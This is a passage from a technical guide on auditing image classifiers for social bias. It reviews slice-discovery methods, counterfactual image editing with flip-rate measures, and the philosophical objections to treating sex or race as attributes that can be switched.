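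Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery. A slice is useful only if the classifier does badly on it and its pictures share something a person can name. Some methods start from the classifier's errors, and others start from hypotheses generated by a language model. A more recent method has an AI agent carry out the whole investigation.

### Grouping the errors and describing the groups

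Domino, an early method that later ones often use for comparison, works in three steps:

1. Embed. Convert every test picture into a list of numbers with CLIP or a similar model.
2. Slice. Fit a statistical model that groups pictures with similar numbers, similar true labels and similar predictions, so that errors of the same kind tend to end up together.
3. Describe. Find the phrases that lie closest to each group.

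To measure how well Domino works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36 percent of the known slices, while earlier methods found at most 23 percent. It also produced the exact name of the slice in 35 percent of cases.

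Bias-to-Text, a method from Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, skips the grouping and goes straight to words. A captioning model describes the pictures that the classifier got wrong, and a second program extracts the most common keywords. Each keyword a then gets a score,

s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct),

where sim is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the keyword and the pictures that the classifier got wrong or right. A word that describes both sets equally well scores close to zero.

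Kim and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts faces into "blond" and "not blond". They used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes. The method found the keyword "man" among the blond people the classifier missed. The classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women.

The keywords still need interpretation. When Kim and colleagues tested a classifier on household objects from countries with different income levels, the keyword for wardrobes it had missed was "cave". The wardrobes were in poorer homes, often in dark places that the captioning model described as caves. An auditor who read only the keyword could easily overlook a bias against poorer households.

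Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, give the job of interpretation to a language model. Their method needs white-box access, because it reads the classifier's internal representation of each picture and translates it into the form that CLIP uses. If z is the translated representation, the method computes, for one class at a time,

Δ = (average z of the correctly classified pictures) − (average z of the misclassified pictures).

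This difference, Δ, points towards whatever the correctly classified pictures have and the others lack. The method retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match Δ from a collection of captions or medical reports. GPT-4o reads these sentences, without seeing any pictures, and proposes attributes on which the classifier may depend. To test each attribute, the method selects the pictures that seem to lack it and checks whether their error rate is at least 10 percent above that of the whole class.

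For collapsed lungs, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, the known bias. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model the records that accompany mammograms, and found a dependence on the patient's age that the written reports had not revealed. The language model cost about $28 in total. On medical images, the method improved on Domino and another earlier method by about 50 percent in Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the known slice.

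A description added afterwards may not be the reason for the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, address this by working with a concept bottleneck model. Such a network first predicts a list of concepts, such as "blond hair" and "heavy make-up", and then computes its label from those predictions alone. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the concepts that matter for the errors. For each misclassified picture, set a concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measure how far the predicted label moves each time. If c is the probability that the network gave the concept, the score is (1 − c) × D(absent) + c × D(present), where D measures the difference between the new and old label probabilities.
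2. Group the misclassified pictures by the network's predictions for the highest-scoring concepts.
3. Describe each group with the concepts that, when changed, would do most to move pictures out of it.

On CelebA, the researchers trained two versions of a network that labels people as male or female. The slices to find were blond men and women with heavy make-up. The method's Precision@10 was 0.92 on one version and 0.84 on the other, compared with 0.63 and 0.64 for Domino.

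The method can also distinguish two causes of error. The network mislabels some pictures because it gets a concept wrong, for instance by missing the blond hair. In one group of blond men, however, it identified the concepts correctly and still gave the wrong label. About 1.5 percent of the men in the data had the combination of concepts that defined this group, compared with 22 percent of the women. The group's errors matter to an auditor looking for stereotypes because they arose in how the network used the concepts to choose a label.

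But most classifiers are not concept bottleneck models. An auditor would have to train one, either as a stand-in or on top of the existing classifier, and its errors might differ from those of the original. Training also requires concept labels, which in this experiment included blond hair and heavy make-up. The method therefore found combinations that nobody had specified, but only of concepts that somebody had already named. It could not have found the child in the hospital's pictures unless "child" was one of the labelled concepts.

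### Proposing biases in words and testing them

All the methods above start from errors, so they need pictures whose true labels are known. Somebody who downloads a classifier from the internet may have none. Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, present a method that starts from a written description of the task instead:

1. Give a language model the description and one of the classifier's labels, and ask for attributes that might affect accuracy, with the values each can take. For "doctor", it might propose age, with the values "young", "middle-aged" and "old".
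2. Have the language model write a caption for each value, such as "a photo of an old doctor".
3. Retrieve 20 pictures for each caption, either with the search engine Bing or by using CLIP to search CC12M, a collection of 12 million pictures.
4. Run the classifier on them and compute a bias score for each value.

The bias score compares accuracy for one value with the average for the others:

φ(value j) = A(j) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(k), summed over all k other than j,

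where A is the classifier's accuracy for the label in question and n is the number of values. Suppose the tagger recognises 18 of 20 young doctors, 17 of 20 middle-aged ones and 12 of 20 old ones. The score for "old" is 0.60 − (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = −0.275, which means that the tagger does worse on old doctors.

Guimard and colleagues tested the method on a face classifier, using CelebA's labels as the answer key. For each attribute that the classifier predicts, they checked which of the other 39 changed its accuracy by more than 5 points. They then counted how many of these annotated biases each method found, in percent:

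| Method | Found | Found, but in the wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-to-Text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 92.3 |
| Classifier-to-Bias with Bing | 12.3 | 6.9 | 80.8 |
| Classifier-to-Bias with CC12M | 10.8 | 7.8 | 81.5 |

The new method found more than twice as many biases as Bias-to-Text, even though Bias-to-Text had the true labels. But it missed about 81 percent of the biases, and it got the direction wrong for 36 percent of the real biases it found with Bing and 42 percent of those it found with CC12M. Guessing would get the direction wrong 50 percent of the time. On a version of ImageNet with labels for factors such as an object's orientation, the CC12M version got the direction wrong slightly more often than right for all four classifiers tested.

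Small samples are probably part of the reason. With 20 pictures per caption, one picture changes the accuracy by 5 points, which is the threshold for reporting a bias. Even if a classifier classifies 80 percent of both young and old people correctly, the number it gets right in a sample of 20 from each group will differ by at least one about 84 percent of the time. An auditor could retrieve more pictures, but the later ones would tend to fit the caption less well.

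Most of the misses occurred because the language model never proposed the bias. The supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* reports that this happened for 71 percent of the annotated biases, while only about 10 percent were proposed but then missed. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, and current models would probably suggest more. Many people would not think of some of CelebA's attributes either, such as arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes.

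The percentages also depend on how closely a proposal has to match CelebA's name for an attribute. With a looser rule, the Bing version found 22.7 percent of the biases, but it got the direction wrong for a further 17.3 percent. About two-thirds of the biases it reported had no counterpart in CelebA's labels, so the labels cannot be used to check whether they were real. Some were trivial, including one of the strongest, which was that the classifier does worse at recognising people as "young" when they are old.

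Retrieval is a particular problem for anyone who wants to test combined attributes. Guimard and colleagues used CLIP to search CelebA for pictures that had two attributes at once, and it scored just above 40 percent even when they counted only its best matches. They also had a question-answering model check the pictures retrieved for the face classifier:

| Source of pictures | Show the label | Show the suspected attribute | Show both |
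|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 78% | 60% | 46% |
| CC12M | 68% | 64% | 42% |

The checking model makes mistakes too, but these figures suggest that over half of the pictures did not fit their captions. In an audit of stereotypes, these mismatches may not be random. Suppose the search for "an old woman doctor" returns several nurses because the search model associates women with nursing. The tagger correctly labels them "nurse", the method counts each label as a mistake, and the auditor attributes the search model's stereotype to the tagger.

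### An agent that runs its own experiments

Classifier-to-Bias writes its list of suspicions once and never revises it. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA that changes its mind in response to results. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and works by writing short programs. These can query the classifier, fetch the ImageNet pictures with the highest scores, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and summarise what several have in common. An investigation goes like this:

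1. The agent looks at high-scoring pictures, lists possible explanations and runs experiments to test them. For a classifier that detects ties, it might generate people in ties in different settings.
2. When it settles on a conclusion, a separate language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten of pictures that should score low.
3. An image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
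4. If the two sets of scores are not far enough apart, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again.

The agent stops after at most ten rounds, and usually after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3. In one example, the agent first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. It revised this explanation after finding that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest.

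To test the agent's conclusions, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for a condition. Some conditions concern the object's colour or material, and others concern its setting, such as a beach. When the object is present, the model returns the detector's full score if the condition holds and a reduced score if it fails.

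About 60 of the models depend on the age or gender of the person with the object. Half of them follow a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on women or a glasses detector that responds more strongly to glasses on older people. The other half go against the stereotype, responding more strongly to aprons on men or glasses on young people, for example.

A parameter, α, controls how strong the reliance is. The paper's main text calls α a factor by which the model multiplies the score, but also says that higher values mean stronger reliance. Both cannot be true, since multiplying a score by 0.9 would hardly change it. The appendix reports that accuracy barely drops for α up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5, so α appears to be the share of the score that the model takes away:

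reduced score = (1 − α) × full score.

The appendix also labels α = 1 "no discount", which contradicts its own measurements and is probably a mistake. If so, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.40 when α = 0.5 and to 0.08 when α = 0.9.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two explanations was closer to the true one. With α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's explanation over that of each of three simpler methods 59 to 62 percent of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50 percent would mean no difference. Explanations also predicted the models' scores better as the agent went through more rounds.

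The agent did worse on the models that reverse a stereotype. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the expectations built into its language model limit what it tests. Such an agent is therefore likely to be better at confirming familiar stereotypes than at finding unfamiliar ones.

The image generator is also biased. When the prompt was "person wearing a tie", it almost always produced a man. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the strength of this kind of bias while the agent studied a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. The agent reached the right answer every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men, because it had few images of women for comparison.

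The agent had more trouble with models that had two planted conditions. When a model required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent identified both in four of five cases, while a version without the self-check never did. When either condition was enough, the agent identified both in only one of five. Li and colleagues suggest that it stopped looking after finding the first. A real classifier could respond to both age and sex, and a search that stopped after finding age would miss the response to sex.

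The agent also studied CLIP and YOLOv8, a detector used for driving, in which nobody had planted anything. Its conclusions there concern settings and poses, not age or sex. Li and colleagues then selected real pictures with and without each feature. The average scores were:

| Model and object | Feature | Generated pictures, with and without | Real pictures, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
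| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |

In all four cases, the difference had the same direction on real pictures as on generated ones, but the sizes differed. On real pictures, it shrank from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and doubled to 0.42 for pedestrians. Generated pictures can suggest a dependence, but these results give little reason to trust them for measuring it.

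### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Many discovery tools produce a group of pictures and leave a person to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They trained a network to detect objects such as giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs, then created groups of its errors using Domino, a similar method called PlaneSpot, and random selection. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 pictures and described where the network seemed to fail.

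The researchers then searched for other pictures that fitted each description and checked them by hand. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching pictures to test.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
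| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors, and about a quarter of its descriptions were still wrong. The check may also have been lenient, because the matching pictures came from the same test set that the tools had searched and could include some of the errors that the description was based on.

The students could not have told which descriptions were correct by how well they fitted the pictures. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a group from Domino or PlaneSpot, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all descriptions of the two tools' groups. Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

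A group can look convincing and still mislead because discovery tools select for errors. Suppose the hospital's test set has 100 pictures of older women doctors and the tagger mislabels 20 of them, the same share as for every other kind of doctor. A discovery tool could group those 20 pictures and leave out the 80 that the tagger labelled correctly. The auditor would see 20 older women, all labelled "nurse", and would naturally conclude that the tagger fails on older women.

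VLSlice, a tool from Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, tries to prevent this by also showing people the pictures that contradict their idea. It needs no true labels. The user enters a plain caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a loaded one, such as "a photo of a CEO". For each picture, the tool computes

ΔC = (percentile for the loaded caption) − (percentile for the plain caption).

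A picture that matches "person" better than 60 percent of the others, and "CEO" better than 90 percent, gets a value of +0.30. The tool groups pictures that look alike and have similar values. Once the user has started a slice, the tool offers similar groups whose values have the opposite sign.

This suits an audit of stereotypes, because a portrait rarely shows whether someone runs a company. In a study with 22 people, those using VLSlice collected more pictures per task and made more consistent slices than those who had only a sorted list. Several people with the list made a slice called "formal wear" that contained only men in suits. One VLSlice user started the same way but noticed the problem after looking at the contrasting groups, then searched for women in formal clothes. Participants also found that CLIP associated glasses with chief executives when men wore them but not when women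 did.

Slyman and colleagues warn against using the tool to argue that a model has no bias, since it cannot show groups that the model fails to recognise. The same caution applies to Classifier-to-Bias, which missed four in five of the known biases, so a search that finds no bias is weak evidence that a model has none.

### Confirming a discovered slice on fresh data

A search always produces its most striking groups, whether or not the classifier is biased. Some newer methods include a statistical test, such as *GH-ESD* (2025), in which language and vision models propose where an object detector fails and the method checks each proposal against the errors. But a test on the pictures that suggested a slice will tend to agree with the suggestion. The auditor needs other pictures, and should plan for them before the search starts:

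1. Set aside a random half of the labelled pictures.
2. Search the other half, and write down each suspicion so that a stranger could apply it, for example "women doctors with a child in the picture".
3. Have a concept labeller mark the pictures that were set aside, without seeing the tagger's output.
4. Compare the new slice with a matched one, here men doctors with a child in the picture, and correct for the number of suspicions under test.

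The matched slice is necessary because discovery tools look for errors, and not every error is a stereotype. If the tagger also labels men "nurse" when there is a child in the picture, it is responding to the child and not to the person's sex. The error may still be worth fixing, but it isn't a gender stereotype.

The half that was set aside may have too few pictures of a rare slice. The auditor then has to collect more, and should choose them by the written description, without looking at the tagger's labels. If the gap does not appear in the new pictures, the auditor should drop the suspicion, however well it fitted the pictures that prompted it.

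## Changing one attribute of a person in an image

New photographs can confirm that the hospital's tagger labels women doctors "nurse" more often than men doctors, but they cannot show that sex is the reason, because the women and men are different people in different pictures. Even if an auditor matches the two slices on coats, badges and children, the women may stand further from the camera, or more of their pictures may come from the wards. Matching removes only the differences that somebody has labelled, and the auditor would run out of matching pictures long before covering every possible difference.

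A counterfactual pair would avoid this by showing the same person in the same coat and corridor, once as a man and once as a woman. Nobody can photograph such a pair, so researchers make one or both images with software.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the uncontrolled differences matter. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick a salary bracket and an education level for people in portraits. Some portraits were ordinary photographs from the VisBias benchmark, and the others were real photographs in which the researchers had edited only the face. The table shows how far the answers for each group differed from the answers for everyone, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

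| Group | Salary, ordinary photos | Salary, edited faces | Education, ordinary photos | Education, edited faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Most differences were smaller when only the faces varied, which suggests that clothes and settings had produced much of them. But the difference in education for Black people was larger, so ordinary photographs may also mask a classifier's response to the face. The two sets of images show different people, so the comparison is rough.

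### Counting flips within pairs

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the label changes. If xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two versions of picture i, the flip rate for n pairs is

(1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. This number has no direction, so an auditor should also report the net change. Suppose the tagger says "doctor" for 120 of 200 male versions and for 104 of the 200 female versions. In 20 pairs only the male version gets "doctor", and in 4 pairs only the female version does. The flip rate is 24/200, or 12 percent, and the net change is (20 − 4)/200, or 8 points in favour of men. If 12 pairs had flipped each way, the flip rate would be the same and the net change would be zero. The labels might then be fragile, or the tagger might favour men in some settings and women in others.

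Pairs also need fewer pictures than slices do. The margin of error for the net change depends mainly on how many pairs flipped:

1.96 × √(24 − 16²/200) / 200 = 4.7 points.

For two slices of 200 unrelated pictures with the same rates, the margin would be 9.7 points. Reducing it to 4.7 points would take about four times as many pictures.

Comparing only labels can miss smaller effects. If the tagger's score for "doctor" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the label stays the same. An auditor who can see the scores should therefore also average the score differences.

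### The same people in a dress shop and a garage

An early design kept the person fixed and changed the scene. In *To "See" is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial tagging services, from Amazon, Clarifai, Imagga, IBM and Microsoft. They took 597 portraits from a psychology database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, and replaced the white background with each of eight scenes. They chose four scenes as stereotypically feminine, such as a wedding dress shop and a nursery, and four as stereotypically masculine, such as a garage and a sports bar. American crowdworkers then rated the scenes from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The median ratings were 0 for the dress shop and 9 for the garage, but 5 for both a kindergarten and a university classroom, which the researchers had expected to differ.

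The researchers counted a person as tagged female if the service returned more feminine than masculine tags. The portraits show 307 women and 290 men. Clarifai's results included these:

| Background | Tagged female | Tagged male | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 359 | 110 |
| Wedding dress shop | 370 | 115 | 112 |
| Garage | 17 | 404 | 176 |
| Sports bar | 250 | 307 | 40 |

The sports bar does not fit the pattern, because the crowdworkers rated it masculine but Clarifai tagged more people female there than with no background. The other services mostly became less likely to mention gender when a background was added. Amazon's tagged 329 people female with no background and none in the garage, but it gave no gender for 389 people there. IBM's did not lean towards either gender for anyone in five of the eight scenes.

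Scenes that fitted the stereotype sometimes made the tags more accurate. Clarifai's F₁ score for women rose from 0.59 with no background to 0.88 in the dress shop, but fell to 0.10 in the garage. For men it fell from 0.89 to 0.57 in the dress shop. Barlas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the service that recognised gender best also came closest to human stereotyping.

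The study used only one picture per scene, so the effect of the dress shop may be due to something other than its femininity. A tag such as "bride" could describe the shop rather than the person. The researchers collected the tags in December 2019, and the services have probably changed since.

The question for the hospital is the opposite one, whether a person's sex changes the job label. Pasting all 597 people into the same picture of a hospital corridor would come closer to answering it, but the auditor would still be comparing different people.

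### One photograph with ten faces

Chen, Huang and colleagues kept the scene and changed the person. They chose eight photographs for each of six jobs: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. An image editor from Google then made ten versions of each photograph, covering five racial groups and two sexes, with instructions to keep the body, clothes, pose and background. The 480 resulting images are the basis of REFLECT, a benchmark that the researchers released in January 2026. They ran it on five models that have since been superseded, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has three tasks:

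1. Show two versions of a photograph and ask which person seems to earn more, which seems better educated, or which the model would feel more comfortable approaching for directions.
2. Show one version and ask for a salary bracket or a level of education.
3. Show one version with a job title and a short biography, and ask for a recommended salary in dollars.

In the first task, the models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the people they would rather approach. Gemini's answers about income were especially lopsided, with one group winning more than 90 percent of the time in 79 percent of the 45 pairings of groups. But the prompt told the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. The answers therefore show that the models know the stereotypes, but are not evidence that they would act on them. The researchers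 discarded 19 percent of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

The prompt for the second task contains no such instruction. Four of the models gave men higher salary brackets than women, and the fifth, DeepSeek-VL2, gave nearly the same answer for everyone.

The third task is the closest to a real decision, and its results were the least uniform. Changing only the face changed the recommended salary, but the size and direction of the racial gaps depended on the model and the job. The gaps were largest for chief executives, and gaps by sex were usually smaller than those by race. These gaps are averages, which a few very high recommendations can distort. The task produced 24,000 prompts per model, but they use only 48 original photographs, so they provide much less evidence than 24,000 independent prompts would.

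### How many edits survive inspection

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 image editor that follows written instructions, to change the sex of 720 people in CelebA and 632 in LFW, another public set of face photographs. Five annotators then compared each edited picture with the original. They judged whether nine features that tend to differ between the sexes, such as facial hair, jawline and hairline, had changed properly and whether the rest of the face had stayed the same.

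The researchers kept a pair only if at least three annotators accepted it. That left 230 pairs from CelebA (32 percent) and 144 from LFW (23 percent). Five other people then checked these pairs. By majority vote, they judged that the sex had changed as intended in 97 percent of the CelebA pairs and 99 percent of the LFW pairs, and that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96 percent and 94 percent, respectively.

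Jung, Yu and colleagues used these pairs to test small networks that recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. In networks with ordinary training, changing the person's sex in the image flipped 10.3 percent of the predicted labels for blond hair and 18.1 percent of those for smiling.

### Equal pairs do not guarantee equal groups

Earlier studies had found that, for data in tables and under certain conditions, a classifier that gives both versions of every pair the same label also treats men and women alike as groups. Jung, Yu and colleagues tested whether this holds for images by training networks with "counterfactual pairing", which penalises a network when its outputs for the two versions of a picture differ. They measured how far a classifier violates separation as the larger of two gaps between the sexes, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates.

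The table shows the results for blond hair, in percent and percentage points. The last column shows how often the label flipped when the researchers changed only the length of a person's hair.

| Training | Flips when sex changes | Gap between the sexes | Flips when hair length changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 47.1 | 15.3 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5 | 51.0 | 20.4 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4 | 13.2 | 10.9 |

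Counterfactual pairing removed three quarters of the flips, but the gap between the sexes rose slightly. The rise could be chance, since the gap varied by more than that between training runs.

The researchers explain this with a third property, G, which is correlated with sex but not caused by it. Their example is hair length. Suppose a network ignores everything the editor changes when it edits a person's sex. Its output can then depend only on X_Y, the part of the picture that shows the right answer, and X_G, the part that shows hair length. The proof assumes that among people with the same right answer, X_Y has the same distribution for both sexes. Only hair length can then make the network's rates differ, so the gap cannot exceed the largest effect that hair length has on the output:

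|P(Ŷ = y′ | man, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | woman, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) × max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|,

where the sum runs over the possible values of X_Y, and the maximum is over all pairs of hair lengths X_G and X_G′.

Suppose a tagger ignores faces but recognises 80 percent of short-haired doctors and 50 percent of long-haired ones. If 90 percent of the male doctors and 30 percent of the female doctors have short hair, it recognises 77 percent of the men and 59 percent of the women. This 18-point gap is within the limit of 30, and editing only the face would not reveal it.

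According to the researchers, tables differ from images because a sex column usually records something that no other column causes. Anything correlated with sex then counts as its effect, so a proper counterfactual changes it too. In a photograph, "sex" means a set of visible features, and hair length can correlate with them without being their effect.

For the last column of the table, the researchers painted over the hair in 160 photographs by hand and had a second editor turn the strokes into longer or shorter hair. Counterfactual pairing had made the network more dependent on hair length. The researchers suggest that when a network can no longer use one easy clue, it relies more on the next.

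The paper's own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, averages an ordinarily trained network's outputs for the two versions of a picture, then trains a new network to give that average for both. This cut the gap between the sexes to 13.2 points, but accuracy fell from 95.5 to 93.1 percent.

A classifier that treats groups equally can still change its prediction when one attribute of a person in an image changes. On LFW, one method designed for groups cut the gap between them from 7.7 to 2.2 points but left a flip rate of 16.1 percent, so an auditor needs to measure both the gap and the flip rate.

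### What else the editor changes

These numbers depend on the quality of the edits. InstructPix2Pix tended to remove make-up when it turned a woman into a man, and many of the women in CelebA wear it. Jung, Yu and colleagues told their annotators to accept such changes to avoid losing these pairs, so the change in make-up may have caused some of the flips. The filtered set is also unbalanced, because annotators rejected 80 percent of the edits of men in CelebA and 57 percent of the edits of women. About two thirds of the remaining pairs therefore start from a picture of a woman.

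Age is probably harder to edit than sex. Making a 35-year-old doctor look 70 requires choices about wrinkles and hair colour, and the editor may also add glasses, a tired expression or a cardigan in place of the white coat. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) change age with instructions such as "Turn this woman into an old woman", which leave most of these details unspecified. They train fairer classifiers on a mix of edited and original pictures, because edited pictures alone could introduce new biases. More detailed instructions may not prevent every unintended change. Chen, Huang and colleagues included instructions to preserve age and expression, but they acknowledge that changing race or sex may still have altered both, along with hair and collars.

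The editor may also add its own stereotypes, as can the image generators that some search agents use. For example, the editor might give the female version of a doctor a warmer smile and replace her stethoscope with a lanyard. If the tagger then labels the image "nurse", the auditor will blame the tagger for a stereotype the editor added.

### Checking the edits

People can rate the edited pictures, but they notice only the changes they look for. The second group of annotators in the CelebA study checked three properties besides sex, but not expression in general, apparent age or picture quality.

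Chen, Huang and colleagues used a mask of the face to check where each picture had changed. The average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. This is good evidence that the background stayed the same, but a mask cannot detect an unwanted smile. They therefore had a model label expressions, and it gave 12.1 percent of the edited pictures a different label from most versions of the same photograph. Leaving these pictures out hardly changed the groups' results on whom to approach (a correlation of 0.94 with the full results).

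Another concern is that a woman's face on a man's body may look odd. In the salary question, the gap between men and women was 12.9 percent over all the images, 11.2 percent when the face matched the sex of the person originally photographed, and 14.8 percent when it did not. The researchers conclude that mismatched bodies do not explain the main result. But in the matched images, all the men come from photographs of men and all the women from photographs of women, so the comparison is no longer paired and again includes the differences between photographs that the edits were meant to remove.

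Control edits change something that should not affect the answer. When the researchers mirrored the pictures horizontally, 18 percent of the salary answers and 9 percent of the education answers changed, although the differences between groups stayed about the same. If changing the sex of the person in each picture also changed 18 percent of the salary answers, that would be no evidence that the classifier relies on sex unless the answers changed mostly in one direction.

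Editing can also leave traces that people do not notice but a classifier responds to. In REFLECT, every version is edited, including the one that matches the original person's race and sex, so such traces should affect all groups. Jung, Yu and colleagues compare an original picture with an edited one, so some of their flips may come from the editing itself. An auditor could check this by having the editor redraw some of the men as men.

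None of these checks can show whether make-up or hair length should change when a person's sex does.

### The objection that sex and race cannot be switched

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, argue that statistical method alone cannot answer that question. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea that researchers can detect racial discrimination by changing the race of an otherwise identical person and measuring the effect. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) quotes Judea Pearl, whose causal diagrams much of this research uses, defining the central question in employment cases in almost those terms.

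Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain the problem in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* with the example of religion. Going to Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what being Catholic consists in, not causes or effects of a separate Catholic property. Philosophers call this a constitutive relation. A single Catholic can skip Mass, but if the religion had no Mass, resurrection or Pope, it would no longer be Catholicism, and nobody could measure the effect of "being Catholic" without them. Constitutive relations violate modularity, the assumption in causal diagrams that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same.

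Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex works in the same way. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women who applied to its graduate programmes. The gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to competitive ones. The usual diagram treats the choice of department as a separate effect of sex. They respond that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. Without such meanings, only physical features would remain. Treating people badly because of a physical feature would be irrational or mean, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

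*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a practical difficulty for testers, who have to vary whatever constitutes race and hold fixed whatever is causally distinct from it, when there may be no firm boundary between the two. An auditor who changes a person's gender in a photograph similarly has to decide whether long hair, make-up and a nurse's tunic are part of looking like a woman.

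### The reply about perceived cues

A common reply is that a test needs no theory of race or sex because it changes only what the decision maker perceives, such as the names on the matched résumés or the faces in edited photographs. In a related approach, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) treats race as a bundle of components, some of which an experimenter can change.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceiving someone's race also changes how an observer perceives everything else. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who waves a stick and speaks. If the woman has warts and a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell. If she doesn't, they see the same actions as somebody waving a branch and talking to herself.

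They also cite psychological experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and to classify someone as White if they wore high-status clothes. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* reports a similar pattern in records of 330,000 Brazilian workers. When workers had the same skin tone, employers were 10 percentage points more likely to perceive university graduates as White.

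Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that researchers who test for discrimination need to state and defend two assumptions, one about what race is and one about what fair treatment requires given what race is. They do not conclude that such tests are impossible.

The reply about cues is partly right for an image classifier. A classifier computes its label from pixels, and an auditor can give it two pictures that differ only where the editor changed them. If the label changes, the edit caused the change, regardless of what sex is. The witch example doesn't undermine this. If the tagger treats a white coat as a doctor's on a man and as a nurse's on a woman, that difference is part of the effect the auditor is measuring.

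But the auditor still has to describe what the edit changed, and the objection holds there. If changing sex means changing the jaw, skin and facial hair, the CelebA network trained with counterfactual pairing nearly passes, with only 2.5 percent of its labels flipping. If long hair is part of what makes people see a woman, the edit left out hair length, and changing that flips a fifth of the labels. Further measurements cannot settle which description is right, because the disagreement is about what "woman" covers, not how the network behaves. Kohler-Hausmann adds that the word "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it. A flip rate can help show what the network does, but condemning it also requires a view of what is fair.

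The auditor can at least make the choice of description explicit. They can edit the face alone, then the face and hair, then the face, hair and clothes, and report the flip rate for each edit and a list of what changed.

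## Changing a concept inside the model

An auditor who edits photographs has to decide which visible features to change, and the edit may alter others too. With white-box access, the auditor can leave the photograph unchanged and instead change the concept inside the classifier while it computes the label.

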